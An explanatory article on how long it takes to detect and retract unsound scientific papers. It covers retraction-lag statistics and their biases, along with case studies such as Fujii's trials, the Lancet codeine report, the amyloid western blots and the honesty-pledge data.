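# The years-long lag between publishing an unsound scientific finding and detecting it

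## What is an unsound finding, and what are the stages of its detection?

An unsound finding is a published scientific claim that its evidence does not support. The cause may be invented data, a mistake, slanted analysis of real data, or chance. Years often pass before anyone publicly shows that such a finding is unsound, and other researchers often keep citing it for years afterward. The *detection lag* is the time from publication to the first public, well-founded demonstration that a finding is unsound. The *retraction lag* is the time from publication to the journal's formal withdrawal of the paper.

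People act on unsound findings before the problems are detected. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several systematic reviews, which pool the results of all the trials on a question, concluded that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* recounts that some of the pooled trials later appeared to be partly or wholly fabricated. The spreadsheet behind one of them contained repeating blocks of data. Without the suspect trials, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit.

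An unsound finding is one that is poorly supported, whether or not it is true. A finding based on invented data is unsound even if it happens to be right, and a careful team may honestly reach a wrong answer. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that studies the reliability of research, draws a similar distinction in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), which treats a credible finding as one that is worth taking seriously but may still prove false.

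### Fabrication, error, bias and chance

How a finding became unsound largely determines who can notice. Fabrication means inventing data, and falsification means altering them. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* quotes the US Office of Research Integrity's definition of misconduct, which includes both, along with plagiarism, but excludes unintended error and differences of opinion.

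A careful reader can sometimes spot false numbers in the paper itself. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes a trial that reported 32 proportions of patients, all with even numerators. If the numerators were independent and equally likely to be odd or even, the chance of this would be about one in four billion.

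Most false data are harder to see. Carlisle, an anaesthetist who edits for that journal, examined 526 randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance) submitted between 2017 and 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients' measurements, and in 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he had only the manuscript and its summary tables. The 44% doesn't estimate the rate across all trials, because he first asked for spreadsheets only when something looked wrong, and the journal later asked routinely only for trials from the countries that submitted most. He also counted impossible values and wrong calculations as false data, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. He had edited one of these trials through five revisions before the journal published it in March 2019. The spreadsheet arrived only afterwards, and when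 he sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found copied segments that could not be seen in the summary tables.

Honest errors include a slip in the analysis code, a mislabelled group or a contaminated sample. Some can be detected from the printed numbers alone. If twenty people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a printed average of 3.47 is impossible. *Statistical heartburn* (2017) used such checks to list errors in four papers on pizza eating from a Cornell University laboratory, which had not shared its data. A coding slip usually can't be detected this way. *The SORTEE guidelines for data and code quality control* (Pick, Allen and colleagues, 2026) point out that readers need the data and the code to find one, and cite a survey of five major ecology journals in which only 18% of papers from 2018 to 2020 had archived code.

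Biased analysis starts from real data. Researchers commonly report a *p value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect, and by convention they call a result significant when the value is below 0.05. Researchers who try several analyses and report the one that falls below 0.05 are *p-hacking*. Those who replace the planned outcome with one that came out better, without saying so, are reporting outcomes selectively. A reader can catch the replacement by comparing the paper with the plan registered beforehand, but the plan often has too little detail. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, checked 209 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* and found that 93% had a registration, but only 5% had registered an analysis plan that matched the one in the manuscript; nearly all the rest gave too little detail to compare.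 They also found far fewer p values just above 0.05 than just below it, with an abrupt drop at the threshold. This drop is good evidence that some of the trials were biased, but it can't be used to identify which ones.

A finding can also be wrong by chance. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect a true effect 80% of the time. They will get 80 correct positive results. At a significance threshold of 0.05, they will also get about 45 false positives from the 900 false ideas, which is more than a third of all their positives. These 45 results come from real data and correct code, so inspecting the paper or the spreadsheet can't reliably identify them. Small samples and p values close to 0.05 are grounds for suspicion, but only new data can settle whether a result is wrong.

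### What peer review checks

Before publication, a journal usually sends a manuscript to a few specialists, called referees, who judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the reported results. They mostly take the authors' word for the results themselves. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* (2020) reports a survey of 322 editors in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology. Only 12% of those who answered the question said their journal required authors to deposit their data in a trusted repository. Of the 210 editors with a clear view, 200 would support a referee who asked to see the raw data, but few at journals without mandatory data sharing would make acceptance depend on the authors agreeing to the request.

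In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports that as an editor at *Molecular Brain* he asked for raw data on 41 of the 180 manuscripts he handled, mostly because the results looked too good. Authors withdrew 21 of the 41, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were incomplete or did not match the results. Fourteen of the 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts later came out in other journals. Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed, but he could not show it, and some authors may simply have preferred a journal with fewer requirements.

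Authors are more forthcoming when nobody suspects them. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports on nine months in which *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for the trials it sent to referees. Of 68 groups, 59 supplied the data. The request alone led six groups to find errors in their own manuscripts.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers can test a published finding in three ways, but they have long mixed up the names. Suppose a 2010 paper reports that patients who practise a breathing exercise before surgery need fewer painkillers afterwards. In a *reproduction*, someone repeats the same analysis on the same spreadsheet. In a test of *robustness*, someone analyses the same spreadsheet in another defensible way, perhaps allowing for the patients' ages. In a *replication*, another hospital investigates the same question with new patients. The Center for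 Open Science adopted these definitions in 2025. It had earlier run "reproducibility projects" that were in fact replications.

A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an analysis of invented data may reproduce perfectly, and a chance result may survive every reasonable reanalysis but fail to appear in new patients. SCORE, a large US-funded programme that tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences, found only weak relations between such measures, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Reproduction is often impossible, since data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers SCORE assessed. When critics asked the Cornell laboratory for its data, it suggested that they run a replication, which would not have explained why the printed numbers were inconsistent.

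A failed replication does not by itself prove the original finding false. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. Whether a replication counts as failed also depends on the measure used. According to *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), SCORE's replicators reported 13 measures of success, none of them generally accepted as the best. By the most common measure, a significant result in the same direction, about half of the replications succeeded, yet the effects they found were on average less than half the original size. Some of those successes could count as failures if the measure were whether the new effect came close to the original one.

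A replication may also fail because its conditions differ from those of the original experiment. In December 2010 the journal *Science* published a paper on a bacterium from Mono Lake in California that could supposedly use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element that all known life needs. Two papers in 2012 reported failed attempts to replicate it. The original authors replied that those experiments differed from theirs in important ways, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). Authors can always make that defence, and it would carry more weight here if they had repeated the work themselves. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* at the time, asked why they never had. One critic had also pointed out in a published comment that the team had not purified the bacterium's genetic material enough before looking for arsenic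 in it. A failed replication is much stronger evidence when critics can also explain how the original result arose.

### Corrections, expressions of concern and retractions

Journals use three formal notices for papers with problems. A *correction* repairs an error of fact that leaves the main conclusions standing. *Corrections and Version Control*, part of the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), leaves scientific debate to letters and new papers. An *expression of concern* warns readers that a paper is in unresolved doubt. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, recommends one when a credible concern will take several months to settle, as Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports. Some are never lifted, for instance because the original data no longer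 exist. A *retraction* is a notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper's findings. The paper stays online, labeled as retracted. If the error was honest and the underlying science appears valid, the editor may retract the paper and publish a corrected version in its place.

About one in five retractions are due to an unintentional error or a flawed method, according to *Transparency of retracting* (2018), from the European Association of Science Editors. Many readers nonetheless assume that a retraction means fraud. When *Science* finally retracted the arsenic paper in July 2025, its editor wrote that there had been no deliberate fraud or misconduct. The journal had previously reserved editor-led retractions for manipulated data, but had since widened its standards to cover papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions.

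The chemist Steven Benner, who doubted the finding from the start, told Scientific American, in *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, that an honest but wrong paper should stay published as an object lesson. Patricia Foster, a research ethicist, favoured retraction because scientists were still citing the paper. Foster's argument better fits the purpose of a retraction, which is to warn readers. But *Science* gave its specific reason, contamination, in a blog post and not in the notice, so people who read only the notice would not learn what was wrong.

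A retraction also doesn't always mean that the finding is false. In *Slaying the Undead*, Joëts and Mignon (2025) sorted the stated reasons for 25,480 retractions of research articles. Of those articles, 6,913 had problems of duplication or plagiarism, and a copied result can still be sound.

### From publication to the last believer

In 2011 a surgeon elsewhere tries the exercise described in the breathing-exercise paper, sees no benefit and tells a few colleagues. In 2013 a statistician who has obtained the spreadsheet publishes an analysis that shows copied rows. A formal complaint to the journal follows, then a university inquiry, then the notice. New papers and treatment guidelines continue to rely on the result until 2022.

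| Stage | Year | Years since publication |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 2010 | 0 |
| First private suspicion | 2011 | 1 |
| First public demonstration | 2013 | 3 |
| Formal complaint | 2014 | 4 |
| Verdict by journal or institution | 2016 | 6 |
| Retraction notice | 2017 | 7 |
| Other authors stop relying on the paper | 2022 | 12 |

"The lag" could fairly mean 3, 7 or 12 years. The detection lag is 3 years and the retraction lag is 7. The last 5 of the 12 years are a failure of communication, since anyone who looked up the paper could have seen the retraction notice.

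Some of these dates are much easier to establish than others. Private suspicion seldom leaves a record. Publication and notice are both dated, so most studies measure the gap between them, which averaged 1,045 days in Joëts and Mignon's sample. The steps between complaint and notice depend on people with little reason to hurry. Carlisle mentions a trial under a published statement of concern. More than a year after the journal requested an investigation, the authors' institution still had not finished it. COPE now tells editors not to delay a retraction while waiting for an institution's verdict, but Andrew Grey, a New Zealand researcher who hunts for flawed papers, told Retraction Watch that the notice can take many months even after the decision. The final stage is the hardest to date because a paper may be cited in order to criticize it. A COVID-19 paper by Mehra and colleagues was retracted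 in 2020, about a month after publication, and had 1,872 citations by February 2025, some of which were presumably in discussions of the scandal.

Real cases also skip stages. Critics challenged the arsenic paper at once, published technical comments in 2011 and reported failed replications in 2012, so its detection lag was at most about two years. There was never a misconduct verdict, and the retraction lag was more than fourteen years. Most of its authors stand by their data and say they answered the contamination argument in 2011. By their account, nobody has yet shown the finding to be unsound, so the detection lag has no end date.

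## How long does it take to retract a flawed paper?

*Science* took more than fourteen years to retract the arsenic paper, but most retractions come much sooner. About half come within two years of publication. A quarter take nearly four years or more, and a few take decades.

Most figures on how long retraction takes come from the Retraction Watch Database, a public catalogue that the news site Retraction Watch started. In August 2026, Retraction Watch counted more than 66,000 retractions in it. Studies that use the database share its gaps, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

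Joëts and Mignon took their 25,480 research articles, published between 1923 and 2023, from this database. The mean lag was 1,045 days, or nearly three years, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1,225 days. A quarter of the retractions came within 285 days and another quarter took more than 1,387, with the slowest arriving 81 years after publication. A minority of very slow cases pulls the mean far above the median of 640 days. The median therefore better describes a typical retraction, while the mean better reflects the total time that these papers stood uncorrected.

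### Which retractions take longest

Joëts and Mignon also estimated how each recorded feature of a paper affects its lag, holding the others constant. Compared with papers labelled simply as withdrawn, the lag was 51% longer for papers with data problems, 12.5% longer for duplication or plagiarism, about 4% longer for problems with the results, and 17% shorter for faulty referencing. Papers from Eastern Europe took 51% longer to be retracted than those from Central America, the comparison region. Predatory publishers, which take papers without proper peer review, retracted papers 24% faster than other publishers, perhaps because outsiders can easily spot the defects in what they publish.

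These are associations, and for some the causation could run in either direction. Investigation by the journal was associated with a 16% longer lag, but journals may investigate mainly the cases that would have been slow anyway.

One of the study's headline results, that subscription journals retract papers 29% faster than open-access ones, is doubtful. Joëts and Mignon class only 841 papers as "paywalled", far too few to cover the subscription journals in such a sample. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) used the same database and found that only 1.2% of Elsevier's retractions were paywalled, although Elsevier publishes many subscription journals. The label probably records whether readers must pay to see the retraction notice.

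Studies of single fields also find that misconduct takes longest. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median time to retraction of 18 months for misconduct, 13 for data errors and 5 for other reasons. Nearly a third of the papers took more than three years. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* gives a median of 805.5 days overall and 849 for misconduct. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* found a median of 948 days for 748 retractions involving an undisclosed or improper interest, though it was the sole reason for only 32.

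A few authors account for many of the slow cases. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* reports that six people with exceptionally many retractions accounted for a fifth of all retracted randomised trials, and that journals took longer to retract trials by such authors than the rest. The anaesthetist Joachim Boldt has the most retractions in Oppenlaender's data. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that journals are still retracting his papers more than a decade after his case became public.

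Every retraction lag includes time before and after the first public objection. PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers, provides some dates for that objection. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references by EIC*, of the 59,843 papers that journals have retracted since PubPeer opened in October 2012, 20,784 (about a third) had PubPeer comments before their retraction. The median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months.

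Those 10 months are nearly half of the typical total of 21 months, which suggests that much of the lag comes after the first public doubt. The comparison is rough, because the two medians come from different sets of papers and a first comment may be only a question. It also excludes papers that drew comments but have not been retracted.

### Why publishers differ so much

Oppenlaender compared 46,087 retractions at ten publishers between 1997 and early 2026. The median lags differ almost fortyfold.

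| Publisher | Retractions | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.70 | 41 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.65 | 189 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.02 | 480 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 3.97 | 558 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.06 | 643 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.77 | 651 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.50 | 758 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.46 | 818 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.21 | 940 |
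| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.82 | 1,568 |

A publisher can have a short median time to retraction without being good at catching false findings. ACM, a society for computer scientists, made 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two sets of conference papers because their peer review had been compromised. Its median of 189 days mostly reflects that event.

At IEEE, the engineers' society at the top of the table, conference papers also make up nearly all retractions (98.4%). IEEE completed 99.2% of its retractions within a year, which Oppenlaender takes as evidence that large-scale retraction can be quick. That is a fair point about logistics, but 9,526 of IEEE's notices give little or no information about the cause, so readers can't tell how often IEEE found an unsound result within weeks and how often it removed a batch of papers for some other reason.

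Bulk retractions can distort pooled figures too. They often follow the discovery of a *paper mill*, a business that produces fraudulent papers and sells their authorship. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, warns that mills can work undetected inside a journal or conference until a mass retraction skews the data. Hindawi, which Wiley bought in January 2021, is the largest example. Mass retractions in 2022 and 2023 helped make it the source of a quarter of all retractions in Oppenlaender's comparison. A median for "science" calculated from such data depends heavily on how long one publisher took to retract its papers.

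PLoS, a nonprofit open-access publisher, may deserve some credit for its long median time to retraction. Its most common reasons for retraction are concerns about data and duplicated images, which readers can still find many years after publication. A publisher that refused to reconsider papers more than two years old would have a median below two years, but its readers would be worse off.

### How common retraction has become

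*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) measures how the risk of retraction has changed. It covers more than 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021, of which journals had retracted about 31,000 by October 2025. For each publication year, it divides the number of retracted papers by the number of all papers to get the *incidence* of retraction. The division corrects for growth in the number of papers, which would produce more retractions even at a constant risk.

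The incidence of retractions grew roughly exponentially. Venturini and colleagues estimate that it doubled every 5.6 years, which is growth of about 13% a year. Even so, journals had retracted only about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021.

Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, used a different collection of retractions, drawn from journals' own websites. They found 11.82 retractions per 10,000 among nearly 42 million articles from 2000 to 2024. That is also about 0.12%, but averaged over 25 years, and their rate for 2022 alone was 42.58 per 10,000. The average rates by field ranged from 3.49 per 10,000 in physics to 33.97 in electrical engineering and computer science. In human-computer interaction, a small speciality, journals had retracted nearly 9% of articles.

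Venturini and colleagues put the 2021 incidence in China and India at about 4.5 times the world average, and in the United States at about a fifth of the average. It doubled every 3.5 years in China but has recently been flat or falling in the United States.

A higher incidence of retractions can mean more unsound papers, more people looking for them, or journals that are more willing to retract. Venturini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. Physics, for example, may have few retractions because its papers are sounder or because fewer people check them for fraud.

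### Are retractions getting faster?

A 2013 study in *PLOS ONE* appeared to show that papers were being retracted much sooner. According to Palmer's *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*, the study found that the mean time to retraction had fallen from 49.82 months for papers published up to 2002 to 23.82 months for later ones. Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, welcomed this as a sign that science was getting better at correcting itself. The study noted, more cautiously, that some recent papers in need of retraction might not have been recognised yet.

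Their caveat could account for much of the fall. If journals always retracted a third of flawed papers after 1 year, a third after 3 years and a third after 10, the true mean lag would be (1 + 3 + 10) / 3, or about 4.7 years. But among papers published four years ago, only the retractions at 1 and 3 years would have happened so far, so the mean observed lag would be (1 + 3) / 2, or 2 years. Someone who compared these papers with papers from twelve years ago would conclude that the lag had fallen by more than half, although it had not changed.

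The papers in the 2013 study's later group had been in print for at most a decade, and many for only a few years. Papers in the earlier group had been in print much longer, leaving more time for retractions that come many years after publication.

Newer studies have the same problem. Venturini and colleagues found a median lag of about 21 years for retracted papers from 1992 and about 2 years for those from the last decade they studied, and they read the decline as a sign of faster detection. But their data ended in October 2025, so a paper from 2015 could not have a lag of more than about ten years. They reduced this bias by leaving out papers published after 2021, but papers from 2021 had still had only about four years to be retracted. In Joëts and Mignon's sample, nearly a quarter of all retractions took longer than that.

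Joëts and Mignon estimate that the lag shortens by 7% with each later year of publication, which would compound to a reduction of more than three quarters over twenty years. They use survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Medical studies include patients who are still alive at the end, counting them as having survived at least that long. Joëts and Mignon's sample has no equivalent group, because it consists only of papers that journals had already retracted. A paper from 2020 that a journal retracts in 2032 is missing from the sample, so the model cannot account for it.

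The missing retractions appear later. In October 2026, *Computers in Biology and Medicine* retracted 13 papers published from 2019 to 2023 for suspicious authorship changes and irrelevant citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026). Four were by a former editor-in-chief. A count made a year earlier would have included all 13 as unretracted.

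Grouping retractions by the year of the notice instead of the year of publication avoids this cut-off but introduces another distortion. If the number of flawed papers published each year in the example above doubles every 5.6 years, quick retractions are overrepresented among the notices issued in any one year, because many more flawed papers were published recently than ten years before. The mean lag for those notices is about 3.1 years, well short of the true 4.7.

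Some of the improvement may be real. Journals rarely retracted anything in the early 1990s, so a flawed paper from 1992 was often not retracted until they became more willing to do so, whereas readers were already more watchful when a 2015 paper came out. But later evidence does not support the large drop the 2013 study reported. Joëts and Mignon's mean works out at 34 months, ten months more than the figure for papers after 2002, even though most retracted papers are recent. In rheumatology the median was 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 in 2010–2019 and 17 in 2020–2023, with no significant trend. The first period had only 18 retractions, so the analysis could have missed a moderate change.

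A fairer test would give every cohort the same amount of time, for instance by comparing the share of all 2010 papers that were retracted within three years with the same share for 2020. Even then, a higher share for 2020 could come from more bad papers rather than from journals retracting them faster.

The average lag can also rise as journals improve. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 14 November reported in its headline that retractions of old papers are increasing. If journals are now clearing a backlog, their retraction notices will show longer lags even while they handle new complaints faster than before.

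### Papers that no journal retracts

All these figures leave out unsound papers that journals never retract. Suppose ten papers are unsound and a journal retracts two of them after two years each. The recorded mean lag is two years, no matter how long the other eight remain unretracted.

Estimates of how many such papers exist vary enormously, partly because they count different things. The Scientist's *retraction watch* page carried a report from around 2018 that some 35,000 papers may contain duplicated images serious enough to warrant retraction. That is more than half the total number of retractions now in the Retraction Watch Database, though journals have presumably retracted some of the 35,000 since then. Venturini and colleagues cite surveys in which about 2% of scientists admit to serious misconduct, and think this is probably too low. That figure is many times the 0.12% of papers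 from 2021 that journals have retracted, although it counts scientists rather than papers.

*Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Regensburg, gives the highest estimate, that 40% to over 80% of the unretracted literature is unreliable. The post puts the retraction rate in recent years at about 0.2%, which would mean that journals retract at most one unreliable paper in 200. The estimate is far more plausible if "unreliable" covers every result that fails to replicate than if it covers only papers with demonstrable errors or false data.

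The conclusion also holds for lower estimates. If only 2% of papers were unsound, a retraction rate of 0.12% would still cover at most 6% of them. As long as journals retract fewer than half of all unsound papers, the typical unsound paper has no retraction date, and the two-year median applies only to the minority that were caught and retracted.

That minority is also unrepresentative. Journals can retract a paper more easily for a copied image or a faked peer review than for a fluke result. Some editors and researchers also prefer milder notices. One scientist quoted in The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates a symptom of a strained system* would mark fraudulent papers with an editorial note of concern instead of retracting them. Expressions of concern make up 27% of SAGE's entries in the Retraction Watch Database, and Oppenlaender, like most who study the lag, excluded them from the analysis.

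## How did fabricated data go unnoticed for years?

Sometimes nobody examines the evidence closely for years. In other cases, critics object publicly early on, but the people with the power to act do nothing. The six cases below include both kinds of delay. They are famous because the paper was influential, the evidence was striking or the delay was long, so they aren't a random sample and can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs. But enough dates are public in each case to show at which stages the delays occurred.

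### Yoshitaka Fujii's anaesthesia trials

Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published randomised trials from 1991 onwards, many of them on drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. In April 2000 three anaesthetists in Germany, Peter Kranke, Christian Apfel and Norbert Roewer, wrote to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* that Fujii's data on one such drug were "incredibly nice". In paper after paper, almost the same number of patients had headaches in every treatment group. Even if a drug has no effect on headaches, chance should make those counts vary. The journal printed the letter with a reply in which Fujii defended his results, and he went on publishing trials until 2011.

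Toho University dismissed Fujii in February 2012 because eight of his studies lacked ethical approval. The next month Carlisle, who later found the copied rows in manuscripts at *Anaesthesia*, published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials. For 28 of the 33 variables he tested, the reported figures did not vary as they would under random allocation. In the most extreme case, the probability of such figures arising by chance was below 1 in 10³³. In June 2012 an inquiry by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists reported that 172 of the 212 Fujii papers it examined contained fabricated data, and it judged 126 of those entirely invented. It could confirm only three as sound and could not reach a conclusion about the other 37. Journals then began retracting Fujii's papers in bulk, twelve years after the letter.

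### Testing whether trial groups are too alike

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups will differ slightly in age, weight and so on before treatment starts. Carlisle's method relies on the fact that statisticians can calculate how large those differences should typically be. People who invent data tend to overlook these differences.

Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients, and the patients' ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The difference between the two average ages then has a standard error (its typical size under random allocation) of √(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 years. Under a normal distribution, chance produces a difference of less than 0.1 years, or a twentieth of the standard error, about 4% of the time.

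One close match means little, but the probability that five separate trials of this design would all have age differences below 0.1 years is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. Carlisle's analyses apply the same reasoning to many variables at once. An analyst can turn each baseline difference into a p value, and in properly randomised trials these p values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many close to 1 means the groups are too alike, and too many close to 0 means they are too different.

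Honest trials can fail the test for several reasons. If the average ages in the example are rounded to whole years, the two groups' averages will match about one time in five. Five matches in a row have a probability of about one in 3,500, so among thousands of trials it will turn up by chance. Some trials deliberately balance their groups by age or sex. Height and weight are correlated, so an analyst who treats them as independent will exaggerate the evidence. Mislabeling a standard deviation as a standard error makes the groups look far too alike. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to ask for the patient records, and the evidence is much stronger across 168 trials by one author than in a single trial. The test can't identify who invented the data, or distinguish invention from every kind of error.

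### Codeine in breast milk

A 13-day-old boy died in 2005 with a high concentration of morphine in his blood. His mother had been taking Tylenol with codeine, which the body partly converts to morphine. In 2006 *The Lancet* published a report on the case by Gideon Koren, a pharmacologist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), and colleagues. They concluded that the mother's genes made her convert codeine unusually fast, and that she had passed a lethal dose of morphine to her son in her milk.

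Regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada later cautioned nursing mothers against codeine, and doctors changed what they prescribed. Zipursky, Pang and colleagues found that codeine made up 71.9% of the opioid prescriptions that women filled after giving birth in late 2010, but only 39.0% in 2017. The rest were for morphine, oxycodone and hydromorphone, which are stronger. The case report may not account for the whole shift. The stronger drugs carry a greater risk of addiction, so the advice may have harmed some mothers who followed it.

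Public doubt came as early as 2008, when *The Lancet* printed a letter from the toxicologist Nicholas Bateman and colleagues questioning whether milk could deliver a fatal dose, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026). Koren's team answered that the mother was a rapid metaboliser. A second case seemed to support them in 2010, when Koren co-authored an article about "Baby Boy Blue" in a Canadian paediatric journal. That case was fictionalised, and the journal had not told readers, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’: Pediatric journal’s fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies*.

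*The Implausibility of Neonatal Opioid Toxicity from Breastfeeding* (Zipursky and Juurlink, 2020) made the full argument against the report by working through the doses. The mother's frozen milk contained 87 nanograms of morphine per millilitre. If the baby had drunk a litre a day, about twice what a baby of his size would normally take, he would have swallowed 87 micrograms of morphine. The suggested medical dose for a 4-kilogram infant is up to 3,200 micrograms a day. The mother's genes could not make up the difference, because peak morphine concentrations are on average only 23% higher in rapid metabolisers than in other people.

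Zipursky and Juurlink also published a measurement that the 2006 report had left out, the concentration of codeine itself in the baby's blood. In the original toxicology report, it was roughly 50 times the peak in other babies whose mothers took codeine while breastfeeding. The mother converting codeine to morphine quickly can't explain that. The review's weakest evidence is a computer model that used too low a dose for the mother, so even its worst case fell short of the baby's morphine concentration. But the model reached dangerous concentrations only when a baby's kidneys had stopped clearing morphine altogether, and this baby had five wet nappies the day before he died.

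David Juurlink, one of the review's two authors, asked *The Lancet* to retract the report that year. The journal referred the matter to SickKids, which concluded that it was a scientific disagreement. Juurlink told Retraction Watch that the hospital had only asked Koren and three co-authors whether they stood by their findings. Two other journals, both Canadian, had published related articles by Koren. They consulted two outside experts and retracted the articles.

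Parvaz Madadi reopened the case. She had started working with Koren as a graduate student just before the report came out, according to the introduction to her *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report* (2026). In January 2026, after reviewing her past work, she wrote to *The Lancet* alleging that Koren had falsified toxicological data. The *New Yorker* published a long investigation a few days later, and on 3 February *The Lancet* issued an expression of concern and sent the case back to SickKids.

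This time the hospital found that the report had omitted key data: the concentrations of codeine and acetaminophen in the baby's blood, and the presence of codeine in his stomach. SickKids said its inquiry had determined that this "constituted falsification", according to The Canadian Press' *The fallout of a Lancet study* (2026). *The Lancet* retracted the report in November 2026.

The baby's mother told The Canadian Press that the missing data were in the original manuscript, that the journal asked the authors to cut it to one page, and that the data do not change the result. *The Lancet* confirmed that an editor had asked for a shorter case report, but said that authors remain responsible for completeness. If her account is right, the journal had the most important numbers but published the report without them. The notice does not address the scientific question, so doctors still disagree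 about what to tell nursing mothers.

The retraction lag was twenty years. The detection lag was two years if Bateman's letter counts as a well-founded demonstration, or fourteen years if only the 2020 review does.

### An amyloid protein in Alzheimer's disease

In March 2006, *Nature* published a paper by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and elsewhere. They reported that forgetful mice had a particular form of the protein amyloid beta in their brains, and that young rats injected with it also had trouble remembering. The paper became one of the most cited in Alzheimer's research.

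Much of the paper's evidence consisted of *western blots*, images in which proteins appear as dark bands. A band's position indicates the protein's size, and its darkness indicates the amount. Bands from different samples differ slightly in outline, and the grey background has random speckle. If two bands match in every detail, someone has probably copied one of them. A sharp edge in the background can mean that someone has joined two images or erased something. An analyst can reveal these signs by enlarging the image, raising the contrast and overlaying bands. Compression can produce blocky artefacts that look like tampering, so the best test is to compare the published figure with the original scan.

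The images had been in print for more than fifteen years when Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, noticed signs of copying. He had been investigating research behind a different Alzheimer's drug, and comments on PubPeer led him to Lesné's papers. *Science* asked independent image analysts to examine his findings. They supported most of them, and *Science* published the story in July 2022. *Nature* alerted readers that month and retracted the paper in June 2024. According to the retraction notice, the figures showed signs of excessive manipulation, including splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Lesné did not agree to the retraction. Ashe, the senior author, agreed to it but maintained that the manipulation had not changed the conclusions.

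Any subscriber to *Nature* could have raised the alarm from the published images, without access to a laboratory. But readers usually look at a blot to learn what it shows about a protein, and seldom compare the outlines of the bands.

### The honesty pledge

In 2012 *PNAS* published a paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. In one of the three experiments, customers of a car insurer stated their mileage on a form. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles, which would raise their premiums.

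The original researchers and two colleagues failed to replicate the effect in 2020. They also noticed that the two groups of customers had very different mileages before the experiment began. They published the insurance spreadsheet, so other researchers could examine it for the first time, eight years after the original paper.

In August 2021 the blog Data Colada, run by three behavioural scientists, published an analysis of the data with a group of anonymous researchers. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical values, with a few very high ones. In the spreadsheet, every mileage from zero to 50,000 was about equally common, and none was higher. People who report their own mileage often round it to the nearest hundred or thousand, but the second set of readings showed no sign of rounding. About half of the first readings were in the font Calibri and the rest in Cambria, and the Cambria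 entries looked like copies of the Calibri ones with a random number of up to 1,000 added. *PNAS* retracted the paper in September 2021. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them, and the analysis could not establish who had.

Data Colada returned to the paper in 2023 with evidence about a different experiment, which Gino had handled. A modern Excel file contains smaller files, one of which lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. If someone moves a row, that list can preserve traces of its original position. The bloggers used these traces to argue that someone had moved participants from one experimental group to the other.

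This paper was one of four in a series of posts about Gino's work. The bloggers had taken their concerns to Harvard in 2021, before publishing them. Writing jointly as Joe Leif Uri (2026), in *[141] Data Falsificada #5*, they recount that the university's investigation found direct evidence of data tampering and that Harvard later fired Gino. Gino has denied wrongdoing. Harvard could examine material that outsiders could not, including a private spreadsheet on her computer. Someone had highlighted values in it that were 0 there but 1 in a later, published file. In November 2026, the bloggers described evidence of fraud in another of her papers, from fifteen years earlier, after its first author, Adam Grant, sent them two data files.

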